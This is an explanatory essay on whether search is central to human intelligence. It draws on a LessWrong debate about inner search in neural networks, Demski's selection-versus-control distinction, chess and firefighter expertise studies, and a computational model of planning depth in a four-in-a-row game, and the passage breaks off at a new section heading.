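# Is search central to human intelligence, and could human-level ability do without it?

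## The dispute and three meanings of "search"

Search, in computer science and in the psychology of thinking, means solving a problem by working through possible solutions. A route planner that compares roads is searching, and so is someone who tries one key after another in a lock. Since the 1950s, some researchers have held that human intelligence works largely by search. In their view, a person who meets a new problem thinks of several things to do, judges them and acts on the best. Other researchers give more weight to heuristics, which are rules that give a quick and usually good answer without the need to work through alternatives. People inherit some of these rules genetically and learn others from the people around them.

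Both accounts involve a good deal of trial and error. Rules of thumb that work are usually explained by evolution. Over many generations, organisms or craftsmen varied what they did, and the variants that worked spread without anyone needing to understand why they worked. So the disagreement is partly over who did the trying, and when. People also disagree over whether a creature that never compared alternatives could match human abilities. Search might be central to how people do a task without being the only way to do it.

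### An exchange on LessWrong

In August 2022, commenters on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, debated the two accounts under a post about neural networks, Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Vendrov argued that gradient descent, the standard method of training such networks through many small corrections, seldom produces a network that searches internally, because searching takes computation and memory. Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution is also a kind of training and it produced an animal that plans. Vendrov addressed this objection in the post, arguing that a genome is small, so evolution had to favour compact methods such as search, whereas modern networks have room for larger ones.

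A commenter thought this explanation put too much weight on the size of the genome. The commenter considered searching for ways to meet an objective "really central" to what humans can do, and said anyone who denied this should describe an algorithm that comes near human ability without searching. Vendrov disagreed about humans, arguing that people succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate across great stretches of space and time, and that individuals are not especially good at thinking or optimising. The commenter agreed that culture was important but still thought search was too, arguing that a bundle of heuristics could not build a printing press or a steam engine unless it had first gained those heuristics through a long evolutionary process, whereas people built steam engines without breeding generations of ever better engineers.

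Vendrov and the commenter were answering different questions. Vendrov was explaining what sets humans apart from other species, while the commenter was explaining what makes humans capable at all. The commenter said so in a follow-up, adding that search is plausibly useful to other animals too. Eyesight is central to driving, but it doesn't explain why people drive and chimpanzees don't. Similarly, search could be necessary for every human invention and still contribute little to the gap between humans and apes, if apes also search and lack only the means to pass on what they find.

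The steam-engine argument, though, considers only individual search and the breeding of engineers. A craft can also improve over a few generations, without any change in people's genes, as workshops copy one another's techniques with small variations. That would be evolutionary trial and error in the techniques. It is far faster than breeding and doesn't require any one person to compare many designs. The commenter is right that nobody bred steam engineers, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. Only the history of particular inventions can show how much individual comparison contributed.

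Vendrov admitted having less to offer on the challenge to describe a capable algorithm without search. One suggestion was hierarchical control, in which higher controllers set targets for lower ones. The other was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level and, in Vendrov's judgement, very likely does not weigh many possibilities before it acts. Vendrov contrasted it with the board-game program AlphaZero, which examines tens of thousands of positions before a move, but was unsure how to classify AlphaZero's policy network, the part that maps a position directly to a choice of move, when used on its own. The commenter held that the policy network "definitely performs search". At that point both began to suspect that they were using the word "search" differently.

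### Three senses of the word

Vendrov's post uses the narrow sense, in which a process searches if it generates several possible solutions, evaluates them and returns the best. This can be called *candidate search*. It comes in degrees, as Vendrov agreed when another reader asked whether a system must be all search or none. A program that lists possible actions and evaluates the consequences of each is at one end of the range, and a thermostat, which turns a reading directly into an action, is at the other.

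John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose earlier claims the post disputed, used "search" much more broadly. For Wentworth, a search process is anything that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. *General problem-solving* is a better name for this, because the definition doesn't specify how the plan is produced. Listing actions and checking their consequences is one method, though Wentworth considered it wildly inefficient. A commenter in the thread objected that the definition covers lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

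Nobody settled how broad the class of problems in Wentworth's definition must be. Vendrov brought up Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by combining them until each unknown stands alone. It never tries a wrong answer, and it works for any set of linear equations with a single solution. Vendrov found it strange to call that a search. Under Wentworth's definition, whether it is one depends on whether linear equations count as a wide or narrow class of problems.

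Wentworth and Vendrov agreed most closely about humans, so their difference in wording is easiest to see there. Wentworth observed that people with a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on inspecting particular solutions. Vendrov agreed, and estimated that a human solver directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities, compared with millions for gradient descent or for A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Wentworth considered this advanced search, while Vendrov called it "not very search-like". Vendrov's estimate was offhand and not based on measurement, but it still implies that people evaluate some possibilities directly. Whether they would do as well without evaluating any is an empirical question that a definition of "search" can't settle.

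A third sense, *search-like behaviour*, appeared at the end of the exchange with the commenter. When pressed on the definition, Vendrov dropped the requirement that a system literally run through solutions and asked only that it behave as if it did, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, two systems that work quite differently inside could satisfy it equally well.

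The commenter never defined "search", and it is hard to tell which sense fits the remark about AlphaZero's policy network. The network has no goal but winning and takes none from outside, so it falls short of general problem-solving. It also doesn't obviously list candidate moves and compare their consequences. The third sense fits best because the network learned by imitating the results of a search, as Vendrov noted, and so may well act like a searcher. The printing press and the steam engine suggest the wide sense, since the commenter cared there that people can take up a new goal and reach it within a lifetime.

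### Selection and control

Vendrov called the third sense "selection", a term from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which had tried to split the idea of an optimiser into two. A selection process builds candidates one after another, evaluating each, and eventually outputs a single choice, which is the only output that counts. Demski's prototypical example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly changes a candidate at random and gradually accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse.

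A control process can't try out actions before taking them. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its fins. It flies only one path, and every correction along the way matters. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same forum, adds the missing counterpart to the missile, a device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back. The owner finds the target by visiting places until one of them contains it.

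Whether a process can use selection depends on how much time and effort it takes to evaluate a candidate. Demski considers two extremes. If checking takes no effort, a process can check every candidate and keep the best. If checking takes infinite effort, the process has to produce a single good answer without checking any candidates, which makes it a pure controller. Most human problems fall somewhere between. An inventor can think through ten designs for a valve in an afternoon, but building all ten in metal takes months. Thinking is faster because the inventor tests the designs in a mental model of the world, so the results are only as reliable as that model, and a valve that seemed to work may leak when built.

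The two kinds of process also nest inside each other, and Demski's distinction does most to clear up the LessWrong exchange in these cases. A chess program is a controller within the game, since it cannot take a move back, but before each move it runs a selection process over possible continuations. It is just as common for a selection process to build a controller, and Demski cites two examples. Engineers train a neural network to steer a robot by testing versions of it in a simulation, and natural selection tests genes by whether they survive. The finished controller may never compare two options, but its skill comes from a huge number of comparisons made before it existed.

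Vendrov's gloss on Demski is therefore slightly wrong. Selection in Demski's sense depends on a system's internal process, which must try options and evaluate them. Control is what an observer can assess from outside, by asking how well the system does its job. A system that behaves as if it were comparing solutions might be a selector or a very good controller, and its behavior alone may not show which. Demski presents selection and control as two loose clusters, without a formal definition, and some cases fit neither well. Evolution, for example, selects among variants, but each variant is a living creature whose success or failure has real consequences.

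Vendrov remarked that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action, which makes it the same as perfect control. Real people and programs are far less efficient than that, so we can still learn something about how they work from the number of bad options they consider.

### Ten junctions

A numerical example makes the three senses easier to tell apart. Suppose a driver wants the quickest route to the coast and will pass ten junctions on the way, each with three roads leading on. Every route reaches the coast, but some take much longer than others. With three choices at each junction, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes.

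A driver with a complete map and enough time could work out how long each of the 59,049 routes takes and choose the fastest. This is exhaustive candidate search. A second driver applies a rule, such as "take the widest road", on reaching each junction. This driver scores three roads at each of ten junctions, 30 evaluations in all, and never evaluates a whole route. A third driver has memorised the way and evaluates nothing.

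Heuristic search lies in between, using heuristics to choose which candidates to examine further. The driver might extend several partial routes on the map at once and keep only the three most promising after each junction. The first junction gives three partial routes to score, and each of the other nine gives nine, for a total of 84.

| Method | Evaluations on the day | What must exist beforehand | If the driver now wants the lowest tolls |
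|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every route | 59,049 | A map with travel times | Compare again, with tolls in place of times |
| Keep the three best part-routes | 84 | A map and a way to score an unfinished route | Run it again with a new score |
| Score the roads at each junction | 30 | A rule for judging a road | Find a new rule |
| Follow a memorised route | 0 | The route | No help |

Methods that use few evaluations can miss the fastest route. If the three roads from each junction meet again at the next one, taking the fastest road each time gives the fastest route, so 30 evaluations are enough to find it. If the roads lead to different places, a wide, empty road may end in a queue for a ferry, and a driver who scores one road at a time won't know about the queue until reaching it. How far a heuristic can replace a search therefore depends on the structure of the problem as well as the quality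 of the rule.

*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes counting bits of optimisation and asking where they come from. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one solution out of 2^N candidates counts as N bits. Picking one route out of 59,049 takes just under 16. Suppose all three drivers take the same, quickest route. The first got those bits from comparisons made that morning, the second from the rule, and the third from whoever worked out the route. The memorised route reflects as much selection as the full comparison does, though someone other than the driver may have done the selecting.

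### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

The strongest general statement that intelligence is search comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence who also did experiments on human thinking. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed the heuristic search hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a system that works with symbols, whether brain or computer, solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Newell and Simon thought a system shows its intelligence by keeping that growth in check, not by searching a lot.

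Their best-known method for doing so is means-ends analysis, which they and J. C. Shaw built into the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, which the program handles in the same way.

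The Tower of Hanoi shows the method at work. Three disks are stacked by size on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the pile to the right-hand peg, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. It cannot move while the other two lie on top of it, so the new goal is to get those two onto the middle peg. The medium disk cannot go there while the small one covers it, so the small one must first go to the right. The rules allow this move, so the small disk goes right, the medium one goes to the middle, and the small one goes on top of it. The large disk can then move to the right-hand peg. By the same reasoning, the small disk goes left, the medium one goes right, and the small one goes on top of it. The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

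A program that blindly listed sequences of seven legal moves would have up to 1,458 to check, only one of which solves the puzzle. Means-ends analysis followed one line of play and never took back a move. Newell and Simon would have called this search, and in the wide sense it is, but it involved hardly any search in the narrow sense. On harder problems the method runs into dead ends and has to back up and try another action, so it then tries candidates in the ordinary sense. The puzzle also goes smoothly because the program is told at the start that larger disks matter more than smaller ones, and the General Problem Solver depended on its programmers for advice of that kind.

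*Searching for Search* describes human thinking in much the same terms. People often search through the constraints on a solution before they consider any solutions. Someone planning a long journey, for example, will probably need to book a flight and get to an airport, almost wherever they are going. Settling those points rules out many possible plans without anyone having to list them. An observer who looked only for comparisons between complete plans would conclude that the traveller had not searched at all.

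Newell and Simon also had evidence from people. They asked volunteers to think aloud while working on puzzles and logic problems, then compared the transcripts step by step with what a program did. The volunteers set subgoals, tried things and backed out of dead ends. This is good evidence about people who spend several minutes on an unfamiliar, well-defined puzzle with a tester listening. It is much weaker evidence about an experienced person doing a familiar job, who may have nothing to say aloud because the answer came at once.

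### How trying turns into intuition

Watching a learner shows most clearly where such instant answers come from. In a separate LessWrong discussion of whether human learning counts as search, a parent described watching a daughter play logic puzzles. When she starts a new game, she makes moves more or less at random on the physical board, gets stuck, backs up and tries again. The parent does much the same, but often mentally. Over time she begins to recognise solutions earlier in the sequence, and sometimes she sees the answer as soon as she opens a new level. When the levels get harder, or the game introduces something her intuition does not cover, she goes back to trial and error.

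What happened to her early attempts is called *amortisation*, an accounting term for spreading a large cost over many years. Here it means searching beforehand and storing the results as a fast rule, so that choosing later takes little or no search. Comparing all 59,049 routes to the coast would be absurd for a single trip, but a driver who makes the trip every day can compare them once and remember the best. After five and a half years, that averages fewer than 30 evaluations per trip, which is less than judging the roads at each junction would take.

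Storage also has drawbacks. *Searching for Search* contrasts a memorised book of chess openings with a short program that works out the consequences of moves. The book is quicker to use, but it takes up more space and is no help in positions its compilers left out.

The other person in the conversation about the child accepted that working through moves in one's head is search, provided one has a good model of the problem, as a player who knows the rules of a game does. But this person added that people usually lack such a model and need some other way to learn. That is a fair limit on the example, because a logic puzzle has fixed rules and a wrong move wastes only a few seconds. Someone learning to cast iron or fight a fire has neither advantage, and so has more reason to rely on what others have already found out.

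Because of amortisation, it is risky to infer a skill's origin from how it looks in use. A fast, confident answer might result from earlier trial and error by the person, a teacher or a long line of ancestors, or, in a machine, from a training run. So the first question about any impressive ability is whether the attempts were made in a head, a workshop, a lineage or a training run. The next is how many candidates were tried and what resources each required, because considering a few dozen thoughts, building a few dozen engines and simulating a few million games are very different achievements, even if they produce the same rule.

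It also matters whether the ability carries over to a new goal. A stored answer helps with the question that produced it and perhaps with similar ones, while a general problem-solver can start on a different question right away. Changing the goal can therefore reveal a difference that ordinary performance hides, as when the driver who has memorised the quickest route to the coast now wants to avoid tolls. The child's intuition worked on levels that resembled the old ones, but when the game changed, the method that still worked was the slow one she had started with.

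## Chess masters and fire commanders: choosing by recognition

The child with the logic puzzles sometimes saw the answer at once after only a little practice. Chess masters and fire commanders have practised for many years, and they also often act on the first option that comes to mind. If anyone can do difficult work without comparing alternatives, they should be able to. Psychologists have studied both groups closely, and the results are the strongest evidence that skilled people choose by recognition, with little search.

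### Thinking aloud at the chessboard

Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychology student who also played international chess, showed 22 players unfamiliar positions, nearly all from real games. He asked them to think aloud until they made a move, including about ideas that failed. The players ranged from club members to six grandmasters, including Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, who had both been world champion. De Groot recalled in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) that he had expected the masters to calculate further ahead than the others, but they did not.

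Nineteen players saw the same position, in which White has 56 legal moves and can force a win by capturing a knight with a bishop. On average, each player considered just under five first moves. The table compares five of the grandmasters with five strong Amsterdam club players, who were roughly one class below master.

| Averages for one position | Grandmasters | Strong club players |
|---|---|---|
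| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| First moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Greatest depth, counting each side's moves singly | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |

The two groups examined similar numbers of moves to almost the same depth. Yet de Groot judged that four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won from that position, while all five club players missed the chance. The groups differed in which moves they examined. White's bishop was strong and well placed for an attack, so exchanging it for a knight looked wrong, and many of the weaker players never mentioned the capture. Anyone who thought of it had to calculate only a few moves ahead to see that it was good.

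Everyone searched, however. The grandmasters mentioned 35 moves on average in under ten minutes. Chess players may need search even if it doesn't explain why some are stronger. The groups were also small, and the grandmasters differed a good deal. Alekhine mentioned 20 moves and Euwe 76. Part of that gap may come from how much each man said, since de Groot thought Alekhine did little more than summarize his thoughts. Speech is therefore a rough guide to search depth, so later researchers have tried to estimate planning depth from the moves people make.

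The amount of search also depended on the position. De Groot counted how often a player began to examine a first move or came back to one. The average was 8.4 in the position with the bishop and 13.6 in a more tangled one, where no plan or general principle decided the choice and players had to work out what each move led to. Good players often returned to a move they had left and followed it further, a habit de Groot called progressive deepening. The weakest players seldom did, though they considered plenty of moves. So strong players may get more out of the same amount of search by organising it better.

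Later studies have mostly agreed with de Groot. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated his experiment in 2011 with 22 players and two positions, and found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker groups. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an article on chess.com, describes a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters examined 52 positions before choosing, while the stronger international masters and grandmasters examined only 23. Knowledge may therefore replace some search among the strongest players. Raab and colleagues recently repeated an experiment that asked players for an intuitive choice, then for other candidates, then for the best move. Experts tend to produce only a few options and often choose the first.

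### Patterns that suggest moves

De Groot suspected that the masters' advantage arose in the first few seconds, while they were taking in the position. To test this, he showed four players a series of positions for two to fifteen seconds each and had them reproduce the positions from memory. The players were Euwe, who was a grandmaster, de Groot himself, by his own account a weak master, a strong club player and an ordinary one. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the strong club player 68% and the ordinary one 51%. After five seconds with one position, Euwe could place all 22 pieces and had already noticed a rook capture worth considering.

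Masters' better recall depends largely on seeing real positions, so a better memory alone can't explain it. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase tested a master, a good club player and a beginner on real positions and on boards with the pieces scattered at random, again with five seconds' viewing. Shown a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players usually keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one.

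Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They counted pieces that a player put down in quick succession as one group, and took a pause of more than two seconds to mark the start of another. The master's first group in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's groups were of three common kinds, such as chains of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. The chunking explanation predicted that all three players would recall about the same number of groups, since short-term memory holds only a few items, but the master recalled more groups as well as larger ones. Chase and Simon thought the master might be organising groups into larger wholes, or filling in some pieces from general knowledge of where they usually stand.

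To explain how players choose moves, the theory also assumes that they store each pattern together with moves that tend to be good when it occurs. A player who recognises a weakened king's position thinks of the usual ways to attack it, and these become the candidate moves. The player imagines making one, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and thinks of a likely reply. Recognition therefore guides every step of the calculation. The result is a heuristic search in which the player considers only the few of the 56 legal moves that stored patterns suggest.

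By a common estimate, a chess master knows some 50,000 patterns, which would take about ten years to learn at fourteen a day. Chase and Simon described the result as slow, conscious reasoning turned into fast, unconscious perception, which is amortisation on a large scale. Players don't have to do all the reasoning themselves, because serious players also study other people's games.

Players in these memory experiments never had to choose a move, though. People who play for years learn what chess positions look like whether or not that knowledge guides their play, so a good memory for positions could be a by-product of skill. To find out whether players choose moves mainly by recognition, researchers had to interfere with their search.

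### Less time to think

Dennis Holding, the theory's best-known critic, argued that chess skill rests on searching ahead, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate the positions a player foresees. He based this view on how computers play. One of his objections was that groups of a few pieces are too small to capture the ideas behind a plan. For example, the same chain of four pawns occurs in many positions that call for different moves. Defenders of the theory accepted much of this, but replied that common groups grow into larger structures, called templates, with open slots for details that vary from game to game.

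If search matters as much as Holding thought, strong players should become much weaker when they have to hurry. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet reviews three attempts to measure the loss, including one of his own. In the first, from 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall had two grandmasters rate moves from fast and normal games. The ratings were only slightly lower for fast games. But the same ratings did not distinguish masters from middling club players in normal games, so they may have been too coarse to detect a loss.

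Gobet and Simon looked instead at Garry Kasparov, the long-time world champion, who had played against national teams of four to eight strong players at once and so had far less time per move than his opponents. They measured his results in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead over an opponent predicts a score of about 64%. Despite this handicap, his median performance in these matches was 2682, only slightly below his tournament rating of 2700 or more in those years. However, the results varied widely, with the middle half spanning about 200 points, and all of them came from one exceptional player. He could also spend a long time on the one board that needed it and move quickly on the rest.

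In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer program to find blunders in a much larger set of data, drawn from grandmasters' games. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves with about three minutes a move, 6.85 with less than half a minute, and 7.63 when they played at the same fast pace without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst thought the effect of time was substantial and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet interpreted the same figures differently. With less than a sixth of the time, the players blundered only 36% more often, and Gobet thought the rate would have risen more if they had relied mainly on search.

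That last step is doubtful, because extra search time gives diminishing returns. If a player considers three moves at every step, each further step triples the number of lines, so looking two steps further takes nine times as long. A player whose time falls to a sixth therefore loses less than two steps of depth. Even a player who relied only on search might not blunder much more often, and nobody had worked out how many extra blunders to expect. Gobet himself pointed out that it would help to know how often weaker players blunder, and that a program looking for large errors misses the small ones that often decide games between grandmasters.

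All three studies have a deeper problem. A hurried player has less time to calculate, but also less time to recognise patterns in the positions that calculation would have reached, so the size of the loss can't show how much each contributed. Half a minute is also still long enough to think through several moves. Gobet also mentions that strong players sometimes find the best move within ten seconds and with hardly any search. This is clearer evidence for recognition, but it happens only in some positions.

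Gobet's theory includes both recognition and search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests that templates let a player store information quickly, think in terms of kinds of position as well as single moves, and make up for details that fade from an imagined board. Better patterns can deepen a search by making each step easier, or shorten it by showing early that a line is good or bad. In a simulated grandmaster with 150,000 chunks, patterns supplied 85% of the moves considered and general rules supplied the other 15%. These figures describe a program, not a person, but they show that a player can rely on recognition for most of the moves it considers and still be searching. Chess programs that search need to examine vastly more positions than people do to reach the same strength.

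### Decisions at a fire

A fire commander often has less than a minute to make a decision, while a chess player can think for ten. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, most of them fires. The officers described each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over what they had said and, across these accounts, identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else.

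The officers seldom felt that they had chosen at all, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), an officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. At 18 points officers compared two or more options, and at 11 they had to make up a new one. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute.

The interviewers' method probably raised the share of decisions recorded as made without comparison. Officers often couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done, or suggested something themselves, and then counted the moment as a decision even if the officer had never considered an alternative. Officers may also have forgotten quick comparisons, since a third of the incidents had happened at least three years earlier. On the other hand, Klein and colleagues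 asked first about deliberate comparison and accepted another account only when that failed, which should have helped reveal any comparisons. They did not grade the decisions, so the 81% doesn't measure how well officers chose.

Klein and colleagues called the process recognition-primed decision-making. A commander arriving at a fire notices the colour of the smoke, the type of building and where people may be trapped, and recognises a familiar kind of situation. The commander then has expectations about what will happen next and a usual response in mind, often with a second in reserve. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first response in the actual surroundings. If it works there, the commander gives the order. If something goes wrong, the commander adapts the plan or drops it and considers the next one.

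The commander of a rescue crew went through these steps at a car crash. The standard procedure was to cut the unconscious driver free with a hydraulic tool, and firefighters were already shouting for it. The commander noticed that the roof supports had broken and wondered whether the crew could push the roof aside and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining how they would angle the lift, support the driver's back and turn the body. He ran through it at least once more, found no problem and gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

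When events don't match a commander's expectations, he can also tell that he may have misread the situation. In one burning house, an officer led a crew to what looked like the heart of the fire, but spraying it with water had less effect than it should have. The room was also very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues explained it as a response to a mismatch, because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

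### One option at a time

In another rescue, a semi-conscious woman lay face down across a metal sign support on a highway overpass, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander thought first of a harness that fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that she or his crew might fall. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a rescue strap for much the same reasons. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but nothing was simple enough to explain to the crew. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute.

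The commander had generated four options and evaluated each in his imagination, which is most of what the narrow sense of "search" requires. But he didn't compare them with each other. He took the first that seemed good enough, a policy Simon called satisficing. This is still candidate search, with a less demanding rule for when to stop. It is also look-ahead, because he thought through each option's consequences before acting. Klein and colleagues noted the resemblance to de Groot's grandmasters, who also took a favourite move and explored it further.

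Many of the 127 decisions made by recognition had no such sequence. One response came to mind and the officer carried it out, sometimes without consciously checking it. That is not candidate search. An officer who imagines a single plan and finds nothing wrong with it has checked one candidate but has not chosen among several.

These cases differ less than they seem to, because the number of options someone tries depends on how good their first ideas are. If every idea has the same chance *p* of being acceptable, a person who stops at the first acceptable one will try 1/*p* ideas on average. That is 1.25 ideas if the chance is 80%, and ten if it is 10%. An experienced commander and a recruit could therefore follow the same procedure, but the commander would seem to act on instinct while the recruit seemed to search. The difference comes from what the commander learned at earlier fires and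 from colleagues who had already worked out the standard methods.

Someone who stops at the first acceptable idea can miss a better one. The ladder belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was so slim that she slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. Afterwards the commander realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had never considered it, since fire crews no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool. His habits brought four options to mind within a minute but left out this simpler one, much as the club players' idea of a good bishop had kept them from seeing the winning capture.

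### When to trust a first thought

Klein had spent years documenting good intuitions when he wrote a joint article with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent even longer documenting bad ones. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. Their article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's first thought. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities, which takes practice and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is right. Richard Larrick and Daniel Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under identifiable conditions.

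Chess meets both conditions because its rules are fixed and opponents punish mistakes. Firefighting meets them fairly well. At a plastics factory, one commander knew that the smoke should start to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if the hoses were hitting the centre of the fire. When the smoke stayed dark, he realised that the fire was somewhere else. Such quick feedback can teach a person a lot over 23 years, though it rarely shows how an untried plan would have gone.

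People can learn the wrong lesson from misleading feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt them.

Sometimes an expert has no pattern to apply. Chase and Simon's master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Among the fires, the clearest example was at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was larger than anything the local crews had seen. Of the 22 decisions Klein and colleagues examined there, officers made only ten by recognition. They compared options for eight and made up new ones for the other four.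 They eventually called in consultants.

Those officers also had hours for some decisions and often made them in groups, where people have to state their options to discuss them. They may have compared options as much for these reasons as because the fire was strange. The shorter incidents are better evidence of what a lone expert does. In those incidents, officers had to make up a new course of action seven times, and six of those times they did so within two minutes.

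## Four-in-a-row and 121 unfamiliar games: measuring how far people look ahead

The chess players and fire officers could report only what they noticed and remembered of their own thinking, but a player's moves can reveal more. Suppose making a tempting line of three would give the opponent a winning reply. Someone who looks only one move ahead will often make the line, while someone who also considers the reply will avoid it. One such choice proves little, since anyone can be lucky or careless. But if one theory of the player assigns each chosen move twice the probability that another does, ten moves favour the first by 2¹⁰, about a thousand to one.

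This method needs a game that rewards thinking ahead but is simple enough for a computer to imitate its players. Chess is too complex, and Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in a 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in it. Many laboratory tasks are too simple. They end after two choices, so nobody can look further ahead than that. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues chose a game of intermediate complexity for *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions.

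### A model of a player

The model is a heuristic search. It starts with a quick score for any position, based on five features: pieces near the centre, two adjacent pieces that could still become four, two separated pieces that could still become four, three pieces with the fourth square open, and a completed four. Each feature *f* has a weight *w*, and Black's score is

V = Σ wᵢfᵢ(Black) − Σ wᵢfᵢ(White)

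The model also adjusts the weights for whose turn it is, because a player with three in a row can win immediately if it is their turn, but otherwise the opponent can still block. The score is a rule of thumb and involves no look-ahead.

The model refines the score by building a tree of possible continuations. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows the first and scores White's replies. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, which leaves Black with 0.3, so 0.3 replaces 2.3 as the first move's score. The other move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the model explores it next. This is called best-first search because the model always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides.

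Each time the model extends its search tree, it scores every legal next move and discards any that score too far below the best. It then has a fixed probability of stopping and playing the move it rates highest so far. If that probability is 5%, the model extends the tree about 20 times on average.

People also overlook things, so before each move the model randomly drops some features at particular places on the board and ignores them throughout its search. If it drops the opponent's line of three, it may fail to block that line, as people sometimes do. The model also adds random noise to its scores and occasionally makes a random move.

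This gives the model ten adjustable numbers. For each person, a computer finds the values that make that person's moves most probable by running the model many times and checking how often it makes the same moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues then define planning depth as the average length of the line the fitted model rates best, over several thousand test positions. They therefore calculate depth from the fitted numbers, mainly the probability of stopping, rather than observing it directly.

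### Checking the model against pauses and glances

In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit. The model correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. With 20 squares empty, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. Another 30 people watched clips of human games and of the model playing itself, and told the two apart only 55.4% of the time.

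A model can predict moves well without choosing them as people do, so van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives. One, which scored only the positions one move ahead, predicted people's choices less well than the full model. The two models' predictions differed most in positions with several reasonable moves whose merits became clear only much later. In one of these, the shallow model preferred a losing move, while the full model preferred one that leads to a draw through a forced sequence of ten moves.

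The researchers also tested whether the model could predict behaviour other than moves. They fitted it to each person's choices, added a rule that ended the search when continuing was unlikely to change the decision, and used the size of the search tree to predict thinking time. The average correlation between tree size and thinking time was 0.35. They also tracked the eyes of ten players, compared where they looked with the squares the model visited in its search, and found a correlation of 0.54. Squares up to seven moves along the model's preferred line helped to predict where people looked.

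Neither measure was used to fit the model, so both give moderate support to the idea that people explore continuations. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in thinking time. A player who simply recognised the important squares would also look at them, though recognition is a less natural explanation for looking at squares several moves ahead.

The estimated depth is also less certain than it seems. The model fits people best with a depth of four to six moves, counting both sides' moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that noise builds up along a line of play, so the model plans later moves only loosely. The model also stops searching at random, often after its decision is settled, whereas people know better when to stop. The estimate falls when the model uses the early-stopping rule. Comparisons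 between players are more reliable, because stronger players had greater depth under every version of the model the researchers checked.

### What people learn with practice

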